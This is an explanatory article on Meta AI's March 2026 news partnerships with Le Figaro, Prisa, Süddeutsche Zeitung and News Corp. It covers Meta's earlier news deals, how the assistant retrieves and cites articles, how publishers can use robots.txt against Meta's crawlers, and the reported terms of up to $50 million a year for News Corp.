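# Meta AI's March 2026 news partnerships with Le Figaro, Prisa, Süddeutsche Zeitung and News Corp

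## What is Meta AI, and why did Meta begin paying for news again?

Meta AI is the general-purpose AI assistant of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, it answers questions in writing or speech. On 13 March 2026 Meta named four news publishers whose articles the assistant would draw on and link to when people ask about current events: Le Figaro in France, Prisa in Spain, Süddeutsche Zeitung in Germany, and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London. Meta said the partnerships would help publishers reach new audiences and help the assistant keep up with events in real time.

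Meta began paying publishers for a news section on Facebook in 2019, but later ended the payments and closed the section. Since October 2024 it has been signing deals with news organisations again, this time for its Meta AI assistant, and the March 2026 partnerships are part of that effort.

### The assistant and its users

Meta AI is an assistant that most people come across in the search bars and chats of Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta also offers it in a separate app, on meta.ai and in smart glasses. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta advertises it for tasks such as planning a family trip, comparing products, getting help with health questions and building a simple website. Meta launched the assistant in the United States in September 2023 and in the European Union in March 2025, where it at first offered only text chat. Meta had put off an earlier EU launch after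 Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to delay training its models on users' public posts.

Meta AI's audience is very large, though the figures all come from Meta. Fortune (2024) reported 500 million monthly users in October 2024. When the separate app came out on 29 April 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg put the number at a billion across Meta's apps, the South African broadcaster eNCA reported. The latest monthly total is from an earnings call that October, when he spoke of more than a billion people a month, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. On the July 2026 call, according to Meta's (2026) transcript, Zuckerberg instead said that 60% more people were using the assistant each day than before Meta rebuilt it that spring, and that people use it most on WhatsApp.

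A monthly count includes anyone who tried the assistant once, and none of these figures shows how many people ask it about the news. Meta's description suggests such questions are a minority. In October 2024, a spokesperson told Sara Fischer of Axios that most people used Meta AI for creative tasks, exploring new topics or how-to help.

### Why a language model needs fresh news

Meta AI runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. To train the model, engineers feed it an enormous amount of text, compare its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjust its parameters (the billions of internal numbers that determine the predictions) to reduce the errors. After training, the model no longer uses that text. The facts it can reproduce are spread across the parameters, usually without any record of which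 article each fact came from.

The engineers have to stop collecting text at some point, and the model's parameters contain nothing about later events. Suppose the text ends in June and a country votes in September. If someone asks the model in October who won, it may still generate a fluent answer that names the previous office-holder or the candidate who led the polls in June. Some models will instead output a warning that their information is out of date, which is more honest but still doesn't give the person the result.

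The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for ones that look relevant to a question and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model then uses that text to write its answer. Because this doesn't require changing the model's parameters, the model can use an article that a newspaper published an hour ago as well as one from last year.

The difference between retrieval and training matters to publishers. When an assistant retrieves an article for an answer, the article has a known address, so the assistant can link to it. Training combines the article's influence with that of millions of others in the model's parameters, so there is seldom anything to link to. A publisher whose contract covers retrieval can also stop supplying articles when the contract runs out, but nobody can cleanly remove an article's influence from a trained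 model without training it again.

### From the News Tab to Reuters

Meta's earlier payments were for its News Tab, a section of Facebook set aside for journalism, and had nothing to do with language models. In 2019 the company, then still called Facebook, made deals worth tens of millions of dollars to use publishers' content there. After the 2020 US election, Meta cut the funding and sharply reduced the amount of political content in its feeds, according to *Meta strikes multi-year AI deal with Reuters* (Fischer, 2024). It later closed the tab in markets including the United States, Britain and France, and its multi-million-dollar deals with leading news organisations ended too. Meta's explanation in 2024 was that news made up a very small share of what people did on its platforms, according to *Meta partners with news outlets to expand AI content* (2025), a report on the Philippine site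 Inquirer.net. In January 2025 Zuckerberg also ended Meta's US fact-checking programme, which had employed outside fact-checkers, many of them from news organisations.

On 25 October 2024 Fischer reported that Meta had signed a multi-year agreement with the news agency Reuters, its first news deal of the AI period. From that day, users in the United States who asked Meta AI about current events could get answers that drew on Reuters stories, cited them and linked to them. A source told Fischer that Meta would pay Reuters. It was unclear whether Meta could also train Llama, its language model at the time, on Reuters journalism; Meta's spokesperson mentioned only "summaries and links to Reuters content", and Reuters did not comment. Reuters had been one of Meta's fact-checking partners since 2020 but had never taken part in the News Tab, so this was a new commercial relationship.

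Just over thirteen months later, on 5 December 2025, Meta announced a larger group of partners in the post *Bringing More Real-Time News and Content to Meta AI*. The group included CNN, Fox News and Fox Sports, the Le Monde Group, the magazine publisher People Inc., USA TODAY and its network of local papers, and two conservative American outlets, The Daily Caller and The Washington Examiner. Le Monde was the only European publisher on the list. Meta said it would keep adding partners, and it added the four March 2026 publishers in an update to the same post.

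### Meta's reasons and the reporters' reasons

In December 2025, Meta wrote that real-time events "can be challenging for current AI systems to keep up with", a weakness that retrieval is meant to address. It said that more sources, and more kinds of sources, would improve Meta AI's ability to deliver timely information. It wanted the assistant to be "more responsive, accurate, and balanced" and to include a wide variety of viewpoints. Meta told publishers that the assistant would link to their sites, which might bring them new audiences. Its comment about real-time events referred to AI systems in general, and it gave no figures on how often its own assistant got the news wrong.

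Reporters added motives that Meta did not mention. Inquirer.net linked the December deals to growing competition among AI assistants, with ChatGPT and Gemini both taking in live web content and news feeds. OpenAI already had agreements with News Corp, Le Monde, The Washington Post and the German publisher Axel Springer. Amazon had one with The New York Times, Google with The Associated Press, and the French company Mistral with Agence France-Presse. The AI search start-up Perplexity had promised news publishers 80% of the revenue from a new subscription. The competitive explanation fits this record well. Two of the publishers that Meta signed, Le Monde and News Corp, had already sold access to OpenAI, Meta's main rival.

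Lawsuits against other AI companies may also have influenced Meta. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for using its articles without permission or payment, and in the days before Meta's announcement, the Times and the Chicago Tribune had sued Perplexity. A contract protects an AI company from such a claim by the publisher that signs it, at least for the uses the contract covers. That gives Meta an obvious reason to sign, but neither its statements nor the reporting on the December deals cites this as the reason.

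Fischer had offered a simpler explanation in 2024. Meta could push news out of its feeds because it decides what they contain, but some users will ask its assistant about an election or a war whether or not the company wants them to. This largely explains how Meta could call news a tiny part of its business in 2024 and pay for it in the same year. Few users are likely to complain when a topic that fills a small share of their feed disappears, but they will notice if they ask the assistant what happened this morning and get last year's answer. Fischer also noted the pressure on AI companies to keep their chatbots from spreading misinformation, which was acute in October 2024, less than two weeks before a presidential election.

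These explanations are compatible. Meta's own is credible, since a language model cannot report recent events without recent documents, but it does not explain why Meta chose to pay these particular publishers or why it waited more than a year after its Reuters deal to sign others. Competition better explains the timing, though the evidence is circumstantial.

### New models and the Muse agent

On 8 April 2026, less than four weeks after the four publishers joined, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its research division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and began using it in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai. In May it began extending the model to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, Threads and the glasses. Earlier Meta models had been open-weight, meaning anyone could download, run and modify them. Muse Spark was mainly an in-house tool at launch (Fortune, 2026).

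Because of the switch to Muse Spark, any test of Meta AI's answers from before April 2026 measured a different model, and its results may no longer hold. With Muse Spark, Meta also began rolling out features, in the United States first, that show public posts from its own networks when someone looks up a place or a trending topic. Meta said it would include Reels (its short videos), photos and posts directly in answers, with credit to the people who made them. A licensed news article may therefore appear in the same answer about a current event as posts from people who were there or who are only giving their opinions.

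Meta then released Muse Spark 1.1 in the summer and a more capable series, Muse Wonder, on 12 October. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the new models went first to software developers, and Muse Wonder would soon power parts of another product, called Muse.

That product, Muse, is a personal agent, meaning software that carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, describes an app that can read a user's email, book travel, fill in forms and pay with the user's card, and that keeps working after the user has closed it. A separate system controls its access to the internet and asks the user before any consequential step. Muse has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and Meta says it carries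 no advertising. Muse did not replace Meta AI. Singh (2026), in *5 AI apps you should use instead of Meta Muse*, treats the two as separate products and says Muse can do things on a phone, while Meta AI mostly fetches information.

Muse has grown fast from a small base. Within weeks of its launch, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one instruction a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October, and *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) put the number of users above 11 million by 9 November. Meta AI's monthly audience is roughly a hundred times larger, though accounts and monthly users are different measures.

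*Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) reported that the agent launched in the United Kingdom on 24 November, on phones, the web and WhatsApp, with support for local retailers and travel services. It was the first AI agent from a large technology company to launch there, and Clifton (2026), in *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, expected regulators to watch it carefully. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026), dated 7 December, announces the agent's arrival in the European Union, with examples such as booking a ski weekend in the French Alps.

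This publicity is mostly about shopping and travel, but the expansion may also matter for news. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, argues that every country Muse enters brings new users who ask about local news, sport and politics, and that Meta has so far responded by paying publishers. This would mean that the European partnerships of March 2026 helped Meta prepare for a product it had not yet launched, but the link is Davies's inference. In its post about the partnerships, Meta promises the publishers' articles to users of Meta AI and does not mention Muse.

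## What did Meta announce in March 2026, and who are the partners?

Meta announced the four partners on Friday 13 March 2026 in a new post, *Bringing More International News and Content to Meta AI*, and added their names to the partner list in its December 2025 post. The date comes from the update to the December post, which Meta timestamped 6 a.m. Pacific time.

Some reports of the announcement are dated 16 March because they came out the following Monday. They include an article in El País, Prisa's main newspaper, listed by FT Strategies, a consultancy owned by the Financial Times, and Lisboeta's *Meta announces agreement with media outlets to integrate news into Meta AI* (2026), which summarises an article in the Portuguese daily Diário de Notícias. In July, Meta added the American outlet Newsmax to the list on its own page and replaced the March date with 27 July, so the later version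 doesn't show when the European publishers joined.

### A new list in an old text

The March post is largely a copy of the December one. Meta changed "Real-Time" in the title to "International", dropped the phrase "as a first step" from the summary at the top, and listed the four new partners in place of the earlier ones. The sentences about links, new audiences, accuracy and viewpoints are the same in both.

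Press reports from the time show that those sentences were in the December post from the start, which the match alone doesn't prove because Meta has since edited the post. Ponsford (2025), in *Meta signs raft of AI content licensing deals*, quoted the passages on links, new audiences and accuracy on 5 December. Four days later, ETCentric's *Meta AI Chatbot Gets Real-Time Intelligence with News Deals* (2025) quoted the sentence telling users they will now receive information and links from more diverse sources.

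The list of partners was therefore the new part of the March announcement. Meta had settled on its description of the feature and its benefits to publishers at least three months before it named these four, so the wording is not evidence of anything particular in their contracts.

The copying also makes the launch harder to date. In both posts Meta wrote that it was "beginning to offer" a wider variety of content. When Meta used the phrase in December, Ponsford reported that the first partners' articles should start appearing within days, so its use in March does not show that articles from Le Figaro or Süddeutsche Zeitung began to appear that day.

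### What Meta committed itself to

Meta's firmest commitment was that users who asked about the news would get information along with links to articles on the partners' websites. Meta did not say whether every answer would include a link, how prominent the links would be, or whether the assistant would favor partners' articles over other publishers'. Some press accounts overstated the commitment. El Output, for example, reported in *Meta AI will integrate news from major international media outlets in Europe* that the assistant would show links whenever it used the partners' content, but Meta's post does not include that rule.

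Meta's promise to publishers is weaker. It wrote that the links would provide "value to partners, enabling them to reach new audiences", but did not forecast how many people would click. Reaching an audience also need not mean receiving visits. Someone who reads a summary credited to El País has come across the newspaper, even if El País gains no page view, advertising income or subscriber. Lisboeta described the arrangement as a new way for media outlets to increase traffic, which is how publishers would want to interpret Meta's promise. Engadget's *Meta is bringing more international news to its AI* treated the benefit to publishers as an open question, because other evidence had raised serious doubts about the effect of AI search tools on web traffic.

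Meta repeated its December commitment to a "more responsive, accurate, and balanced" assistant but did not define those terms. It gave no current error rate, target or date, so it made no measurable commitment to reduce errors. It said the extra news sources would provide timely and relevant content and a wide variety of viewpoints, but did not repeat the word "accurate" when describing their purpose. Readers can conclude only that Meta wants a more accurate assistant and expects news partnerships to help.

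Outlook Business' *Meta AI Partners with News Outlets to Expand its Real-Time Content Range* went further, saying that the source links would combat "hallucinations", false statements that a model produces as fluently as true ones. This was the magazine's interpretation. A link gives readers a way to check a false statement but does not correct it.

Engadget's reporter recalled that in 2024 Meta AI repeatedly failed to answer simple questions correctly, such as who was Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Access to news should reduce this kind of error most easily, because a single recent article would contain the answer.

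Meta also promised content "tailored to your interests". This could conflict with its promise of balance, since content chosen to match a person's interests may leave out views that the person seldom looks for. Meta did not explain how the assistant would weigh the two.

Finally, Meta committed to adding more partners. It named no publishers, countries or dates, but it did later add Newsmax. Meta did not commit in the post to keeping the partners it has. It wrote that its business decisions follow from the goal of providing "valuable experiences" to its users, and that it continues to experiment with its products. Publishers have reason to notice this wording. Engadget pointed out that Meta had earlier paid them to produce live video and "instant articles", which opened inside Facebook, and then changed course as news became less of a priority.

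Meta's post omits most of what a publisher or user would need to judge the arrangement, including payments, contract lengths, the countries and languages covered, and the dates on which each partner's articles would appear. News Corp's payments were partly known because its own newspaper, The Wall Street Journal, had already reported a figure of up to $50 million a year. Partners sometimes disclose a little more. In December, People Inc. said that its agreement would run for several years and ensure attribution and links back to all its websites, but it did not disclose the financial terms.

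### Le Figaro, Prisa and Süddeutsche Zeitung

The three European partners all publish national newspapers and sell digital subscriptions, so readers who follow a link from Meta AI may have to pay to finish the article.

Le Figaro, founded in 1826, is France's oldest national daily and the leading newspaper of the French centre-right. It belongs to the Dassault group, whose other businesses include the maker of the Rafale fighter jet. Le Figaro became Meta's second national daily partner in France, after Le Monde. The March partners in Spain and Germany were the first Meta had named in those countries.

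Prisa is a listed Spanish company, and the agreement may cover much more than one newspaper. Its media division, PRISA Media, publishes El País, Spain's best-known daily, as well as the sports paper As, the business paper Cinco Días and El HuffPost. It also runs the radio network Cadena SER, and calls itself the leading media group in both Spain and Latin America. Meta named only the parent company and did not specify which of these titles its assistant would use.

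Prisa also had the most experience of selling to AI companies. It signed with OpenAI in March 2024, in a deal announced alongside Le Monde's. In *Global news partnerships*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT users would be able to engage with Prisa's journalism on recent events and that the articles would also help train its models.

In December 2024 Prisa reached a different kind of agreement with Perplexity. According to PRISA Media, publishers in Perplexity's programme let it use their content to answer users' questions and receive a share of the advertising revenue from each search that draws on it. Their income therefore depends on how often people ask about things they have covered and whether Perplexity can sell advertising beside the answers. Meta's post mentions neither training nor a share of advertising revenue, so it is unclear from the post which of these agreements the one with Meta resembles.

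Prisa's stated reasons for the Perplexity deal probably apply to Meta as well. The division's executive chairman, Carlos Núñez, had set goals for AI that included distributing its journalism through more channels and earning more from it. He also presented the deals as a defence against disinformation, saying Prisa's content would help make browsing with AI safe and reliable. On this view, an AI assistant is one more outlet for articles Prisa has already paid for. That makes sense if readers who get their answer from the assistant would not otherwise have visited El País.

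Süddeutsche Zeitung, published in Munich since 1945, is a liberal, centre-left newspaper and one of Germany's most widely read national dailies. The newspaper group Südwestdeutsche Medienholding (SWMH) owned it in 2025. In June of that year, the Berlin daily taz wrote that SWMH had a near-monopoly on newspapers in southern Germany and was planning to split itself up. A month later, taz reported that Süddeutsche Zeitung's journalists were again on strike for higher pay, while the publishers' association pointed to the enormous upheaval in the industry. New income would have been welcome, but there is no public evidence of how much Meta pays or whether money was the paper's main reason for signing.

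Meta may have been the first AI company to sign Le Figaro and Süddeutsche Zeitung. FT Strategies compiled 48 relationships between publishers and technology companies from 35 public sources. Its list links El País to OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, but links the other two newspapers only to Meta. Such lists can be incomplete, however. In late May 2026, more than two months after the announcement, a long list of AI deals kept by the British trade publication Press Gazette still did not name any of the three European publishers as Meta's partners. FT Strategies could likewise have missed an earlier agreement with Le Figaro or Süddeutsche Zeitung.

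### Where can people use it?

The word "international" in the title of Meta's post could mean that Meta wanted foreign coverage for users everywhere, so that an American who asks about an election in Spain gets an answer based on El País. It could also mean that Meta wanted to give people in France, Spain and Germany news from their own countries. Engadget leaned towards the first reading and wrote that the new sources should give the assistant better access to timely information about world events.

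Meta's posts for European readers support the second, at least in Germany. The German headline, as listed by FT Strategies, translates as "Meta AI expands its news offering in Europe: Süddeutsche Zeitung is a new partner". The French headline, also on the list, names only Le Figaro among "several media outlets" and otherwise promises more international news and content, as the English one does. In Spain, El País reported that Meta was joining with Prisa to expand the news and content in its assistant, but its headline didn't name a region. Lisboeta and El Output wrote that the news would appear in Meta AI in Europe. El Output expected the assistant to use the partners' articles to answer European users' questions, but neither outlet described trying the feature.

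Meta AI had been available in these countries for a year, in several languages. *¿Qué es Meta AI?* (April 2026), a set of slides from Miguel Hernández University (UMH) in south-eastern Spain, suggested asking it for a tortilla recipe or an explanation of inflation. The slides show that people in Spain could ask Meta AI questions, but not that it answered news questions with links to El País.

Meta most likely intended the partners' articles for European users in French, Spanish and German, and perhaps for others too. The best evidence is Meta's German headline, but the company has not said which countries and languages the feature covers.

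The answer affects how much a "new audience" is worth to the partners. A German user who follows a link to Süddeutsche Zeitung can read the article and might subscribe. An American who asks in English could get an English summary of the same article, but the link would lead to a page in German. El País could serve such a reader through its English edition, which publishes only some of its Spanish coverage.

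## How does Meta AI turn a news question into an answer with links?

Meta has not published a full account of how its assistant answers a news question. In the March post, Meta does not explain where the assistant searches, how it ranks articles or how it receives the partners' articles. Most of the public evidence comes from Meta's guides for software developers and website owners, statements by a search company Meta has worked with, and a list of tools the assistant produced when a user asked for one. These sources suggest that Meta AI uses retrieval much as Google and OpenAI document for their own models, with software that attaches links to the text the model writes.

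On the day Meta released Muse Spark, the programmer Willison asked the chat on meta.ai what tools it had and got descriptions of 16 (*Meta's new model is Muse Spark*, 2026). One runs a web search, another opens the full page behind a search result, and a third finds matching text on that page. A model's description of its own tools is sometimes false, and Meta has not confirmed the list. But Willison tried several of the other tools, including one that labels objects in pictures, and they worked, which makes the rest of the list more believable.

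### Deciding to search, and where

A model can answer many questions from its parameters, so the software first has to determine whether a question needs a search. Google used to give developers a score for this, and they chose the score above which the software would search. In Google's examples from late 2024, a request for a poem about peonies scored 0.13, while "Who won the latest F1 grand prix?" scored 0.97. With OpenAI's current search tool, developers can let the model choose whether to search.

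Meta AI has had some version of this step since its launch in September 2023. Search Engine Land reported that Jordi Ribas, who headed engineering for Microsoft's search engine Bing, said at the time that the assistant would automatically query Bing when a request needed fresh information. Meta has not explained how the current version decides when to search.

The model then writes one or more search queries. "Who won?" would make a poor query because it names neither the contest nor the date, so the model has to add these from the conversation and whatever else it has about the user. Google's tool returns the queries its model wrote, so developers can inspect them. Meta AI presumably writes queries too, because the search tool on Willison's list would need them, but Meta has not described how. A mistake in a query affects everything that follows. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail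 When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query with the wrong date, which sends the search towards the wrong pages.

It is also unclear whose search engine Meta AI now uses. Meta AI started with Bing, and Meta added Google in 2024, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta AI adds Google Search results*. In October 2024, Huang's *Meta Develops AI Search Engine to Lessen Reliance on Google, Microsoft* reported that Meta was building its own. Willison's April 2026 list mentions a search engine but doesn't name it.

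Meta's crawling suggests that it now keeps its own large index, a searchable store of copied pages. TechRadar reported figures from the security firm DataDome showing that requests from Meta-WebIndexer, the crawler that serves Meta AI's search results, grew 163% from the first to the second quarter of 2026. PPC Land, a trade site about online marketing, reported that the crawler's share of tracked AI crawler requests then rose from about 2.2% in mid-July to a peak of 37.8% on 9 August. Meta would have little reason to copy so many pages if it only passed questions to Bing and Google, though it may still do that too. Meta told users in *Privacy Matters* (2023) that it might share certain questions with search providers.

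Another tool on Willison's list lets the assistant search social media as well as news articles. It covers Instagram, Threads and Facebook posts made since January 2025 that the user has permission to see. The Next Web's *Facebook now has an AI search engine* describes a related feature for US users, AI Mode, which answers questions from public posts in Facebook Groups, Reels and Marketplace listings. Meta has not explained when the assistant searches the web, these posts or both to answer a question about current events.

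### Choosing the articles

A search can return far more pages than the model needs, so the software ranks them. Meta has disclosed nothing about how it does this, and only the standard ranking methods are public.

The most common method is to convert the question and each passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program then ranks the passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's.

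A program that ranks texts only by how close they are in meaning to a question cannot identify the current one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy document that changes a time limit from 30 days to 60. Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the limit. Two versions of a news story that name different winners would cause the same problem.

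One remedy is to give newer articles a higher score. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) combines similarity with a recency score of 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *t* is the article's age and *h* is the half-life, the time in which the score falls by half. With a half-life of a week, an article from yesterday has a recency score of 0.91 and one from 30 days ago has a score of 0.05. The older article can still rank first if it matches the question much better, which is useful when someone asks about the background to an event.

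Dates do not help if the software has an outdated copy of the page. Search systems often store results and reuse them for similar questions, which saves time and money. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) points out that a stored result can correctly match a new question but be outdated because the page has since changed. Whether Meta reuses results for news questions is not public.

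The software then adds the best passages to the model's input, along with the question. Some models can also open a whole page and search within it. OpenAI documents both functions for its models, and Willison lists both for Meta AI.

### Writing the answer and attaching links

A model can have the right article in its input and still give the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models on 144 questions about facts that change. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, answered 70.1% correctly with web search and 48.6% without it. The two strongest systems' errors arose mainly after retrieval. The software had often found the page with the answer, but the model used conflicting information from another page.

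In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, fixed sets of documents. It answered 70.8% of questions correctly with only the right documents, and 64.6% when the set also contained outdated ones. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when the extra documents included pages on a slightly different question, such as a United States record instead of the world record. Many of these pages were newer than the right one, so choosing the latest page no longer worked.

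The models also relied heavily on source names. Swapping the names on the documents without changing the text lowered accuracy by 23.6 percentage points in a test that included false documents. A well-known newspaper's name may therefore give a passage extra weight in an answer even when the passage is out of date. Hu and colleagues did not test Meta's models. Their questions were about facts that typically change over days or weeks, so breaking news could be harder.

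Google's documentation shows how software usually links an answer to its sources. Each citation records the start and end of a passage in the answer and the address of one web page. In Google's example answer about the Euro 2024 football final, the first 56 characters link to Al Jazeera and the rest to UEFA, European football's governing body. Citations don't record whether the page supports the passage, so unless a developer adds a separate check, a false sentence can have a link that looks just like a true sentence's.

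*Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) describes a similar search tool that Meta offers developers, which fetches live information, writes an answer and returns citations within the text. Meta AI runs on the same model and may well create its links in the same way, though Meta has not confirmed this. Search Engine Land found that in 2024 the assistant showed its sources as a link beneath the answer, and that tapping it opened the page inside the Meta app.

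### Licensed feeds and crawling

An AI company can use a crawler to copy articles from a publisher's website, or the publisher can send them in a feed. A feed is a stream of articles in an agreed format, usually with the times each article was published and changed. Meta has not disclosed whether its partners send feeds or let its crawlers past their paywalls.

When an article is behind a paywall, an ordinary crawler gets only what the website shows to a visitor who has not paid, which may be just the headline and opening paragraphs. A feed can include the full text, so the model is less likely to miss a qualification near the end.

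Feeds can also be faster. A crawler has to return to a page to discover that it has changed. The internet company Cloudflare found that more than half of the crawling by bots fetched pages that had not changed, PPC Land reported. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* proposes using the company's view of web traffic to tell AI companies which pages are worth crawling again. A publisher with a feed can send a new version as soon as an editor saves it. It can send corrections and withdrawals in the same way, although the AI company must then replace or delete every copy it has stored.

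A licensing deal can also explicitly permit a company to quote or summarise the articles. A website that allows a crawler has agreed only to let it fetch pages, which doesn't settle what the company may legally do with them afterwards.

However, articles can appear in Meta AI without a licence. Meta tells all website owners that allowing Meta-WebIndexer "helps us cite and link to your content" in the assistant's answers. A link to El País therefore does not prove that Meta obtained the article through its agreement with Prisa.

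### Meta's crawlers and the limits of robots.txt

Meta lists five crawlers in its guide for website owners, updated on 21 May 2026. A site can set different rules for each in its robots.txt file.

| Crawler | Purpose | Exceptions to robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-WebIndexer | Improves Meta AI's search results and helps it cite and link to pages | None stated |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Collects text to train AI models, and indexes content for Meta's products | None stated |
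| Meta-ExternalFetcher | Opens individual links at a user's request | May bypass the file |
| FacebookExternalHit | Creates previews of links that people share on Meta's apps | May bypass the file for security and integrity checks |
| Meta-ExternalAds | Collects pages to improve advertising and business products | None stated |

A newspaper that wants to appear in Meta AI's answers but keep its articles out of training could allow Meta-WebIndexer and block Meta-ExternalAgent. PPC Land describes Meta-WebIndexer as a crawler for search results and citations, so its argument that publishers cannot make this choice, because Meta-ExternalAgent is used for both training and indexing, seems too strong. But Meta does not explain what it indexes with Meta-ExternalAgent, so a publisher cannot be sure that blocking it won't reduce its presence in the answers. Google and OpenAI separate training from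 search more clearly. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, is drafting terms that would let any site state the two preferences separately, but in August 2026 its members still disagreed on several parts.

Meta warns that a change to robots.txt can take up to 24 hours to take effect, because its crawlers may use a stored copy of the file. That is too slow for an editor who wants to keep a breaking story out of the assistant's answers. A new rule also doesn't affect pages Meta has already collected, or copies of an article that other websites have published.

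The file also works only if the crawler's operator respects it. According to PPC Land, TollBit, a company that tracks AI bots on publishers' sites, found that 15% of the AI bots fetching pages in Europe reached addresses that the sites had ruled out. That figure is industry-wide and does not show how often Meta's crawlers do so. To enforce a refusal, a publisher needs a technical barrier, such as a login or a server that rejects the crawler's requests. *Meta Delays The Terms That Let It Crawl Business Sites* (Southern, 2026) reports that Meta has delayed planned business terms that include permission to crawl sites tied to its business users. Under those terms, some sites may also face a contractual claim.

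### An invented example: election night in Spain

Suppose polls close at 20:00 in a fictional Spanish regional election. At 20:05 El País publishes a story about an exit poll that puts Party A ahead with 50 seats. The newspaper keeps updating the same page, and by 20:55, with 90% of the votes counted, the story shows Party B ahead with 52 seats. At 21:00 a user in Madrid asks Meta AI who won. Where Meta has disclosed nothing, the steps in this example follow standard practice.

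A good answer would be that Party B was leading at 20:55, when 90% of the votes had been counted, and that the result is not final. To give this answer, the software must first recognise that it needs to search. Otherwise the model may name the winner of the region's previous election. The software will probably get this step right, because the question closely resembles Google's grand prix example.

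The query is harder because the user has not named the region. If the election is in Andalusia and the model puts Madrid in the query, the search will be for the wrong election. Even with the right region, the search may return a report on the election four years earlier, which mentions the same parties and uses much of the same wording. If the software uses dates, it should rank that report lower.

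The index can also hold a stale copy of a page. If Meta's crawler last visited the El País page at 20:10, the indexed copy shows the wrong leader. If the index holds both the 20:05 and 20:55 versions, a recency score may barely separate them. With a half-life of a week, they score 0.996 and 0.9997 at 21:00. A half-life of one hour would separate them clearly, at 0.53 and 0.94, but it would also give a score near zero to a useful article from the previous evening about how the voting system works.

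Even if the software finds the latest version, the exit poll may still be further down the page. The model could then receive one passage about the vote count and another about the exit poll, and write that Party A has won 50 seats with 90% of the votes counted. El País published both numbers but never reported that result, because the 50 seats came from the exit poll.

The software then attaches the link. A user who taps it finds Party B in the lead and may conclude that El País has changed its story since Meta AI answered. Even when the answer is right, the linked page may not support it. For example, the model could take Party B's 52 seats from a news agency, and the software could link the sentence to an El País page that still shows 51.

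A licensed feed would help most with the outdated copy, since El País could send the 20:55 version immediately and Meta could delete the earlier one. The feed would also give the model any text behind the paywall. But the model could still search for the wrong region or combine the exit poll with the count, even if every article in the feed were correct.

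## What do the publishers give Meta, and what are they paid?

News Corp's agreement has the most public detail of the four, because one of the company's own newspapers reported it. On 3 March 2026, ten days before Meta named the partners, Alexandra Bruell of The Wall Street Journal wrote that Meta would pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years. She cited people familiar with the matter, according to *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026), which quotes the main terms. Meta can retrieve new information from News Corp's US and UK content for users of its AI products, and it can train its models on other content from the two countries, such as the archives.

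Spokespeople for Meta and News Corp confirmed a multi-year deal but would not discuss the money, according to TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*. The reported price therefore comes from unnamed sources. They were probably well informed, but a high published figure also helps News Corp because it gives the next buyer a starting point for negotiations. In May, chief executive Robert Thomson told investors that the company was discussing similar deals with others, according to News Corp (2026).

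News Corp's deal reportedly covers its American and British content, so it excludes the company's Australian newspapers, which include The Australian and the Herald Sun. It is unclear from the reports whether "content" includes books from HarperCollins, which News Corp also owns.

### Up to $50 million a year

If Meta pays the maximum of $50 million a year, News Corp will receive $150 million over three years. The total could be lower, because "up to" sets no minimum annual payment, or higher, because "at least three years" sets no end date. Three years at half the maximum rate would bring in $75 million, and four years at the full rate would bring in $200 million.

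The reports do not explain what would make Meta pay less than the maximum. Part of the payment could depend on how often Meta's products use the articles, or on how many titles and how much of the archive News Corp delivers. Some of the value could also be something other than cash.

News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or an average of more than $50 million a year. The Meta figure is almost the same, but it is a maximum, so Meta may be paying noticeably less than OpenAI.

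Meta's full payment of $50 million would be a small sum for News Corp as a whole. News Corp's *Appendix 4E* (2026) gives revenue of $9.03 billion for the year to June 2026, much of it from property websites and books. The payment would equal about 0.6% of that, or 1% of the revenue of Dow Jones and News Media, the two divisions that publish its newspapers. It would equal 6% of the $802 million those divisions earned before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Earnings are probably the better comparison, because News Corp has already paid to produce the articles and most of the fee should be profit.

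News Corp's results may reflect this money but give no figure for it. For January to March 2026, the company did not list higher licensing income among the reasons for growth at Dow Jones or its News Media division. For April to June, the first full quarter after the deal, it said higher content licensing revenue had helped Dow Jones. The News Media division also gained "incremental content licensing revenue" that quarter, according to AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026).

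The timing fits payments from Meta that began in the spring, but other customers may account for some of the increase. At the full rate, four months of payments would come to about $17 million. Dow Jones's circulation revenue, which includes content licensing, grew by $51 million over the year, but News Corp also attributes that growth to higher subscription prices and more corporate subscribers. These figures are not enough to calculate what Meta paid.

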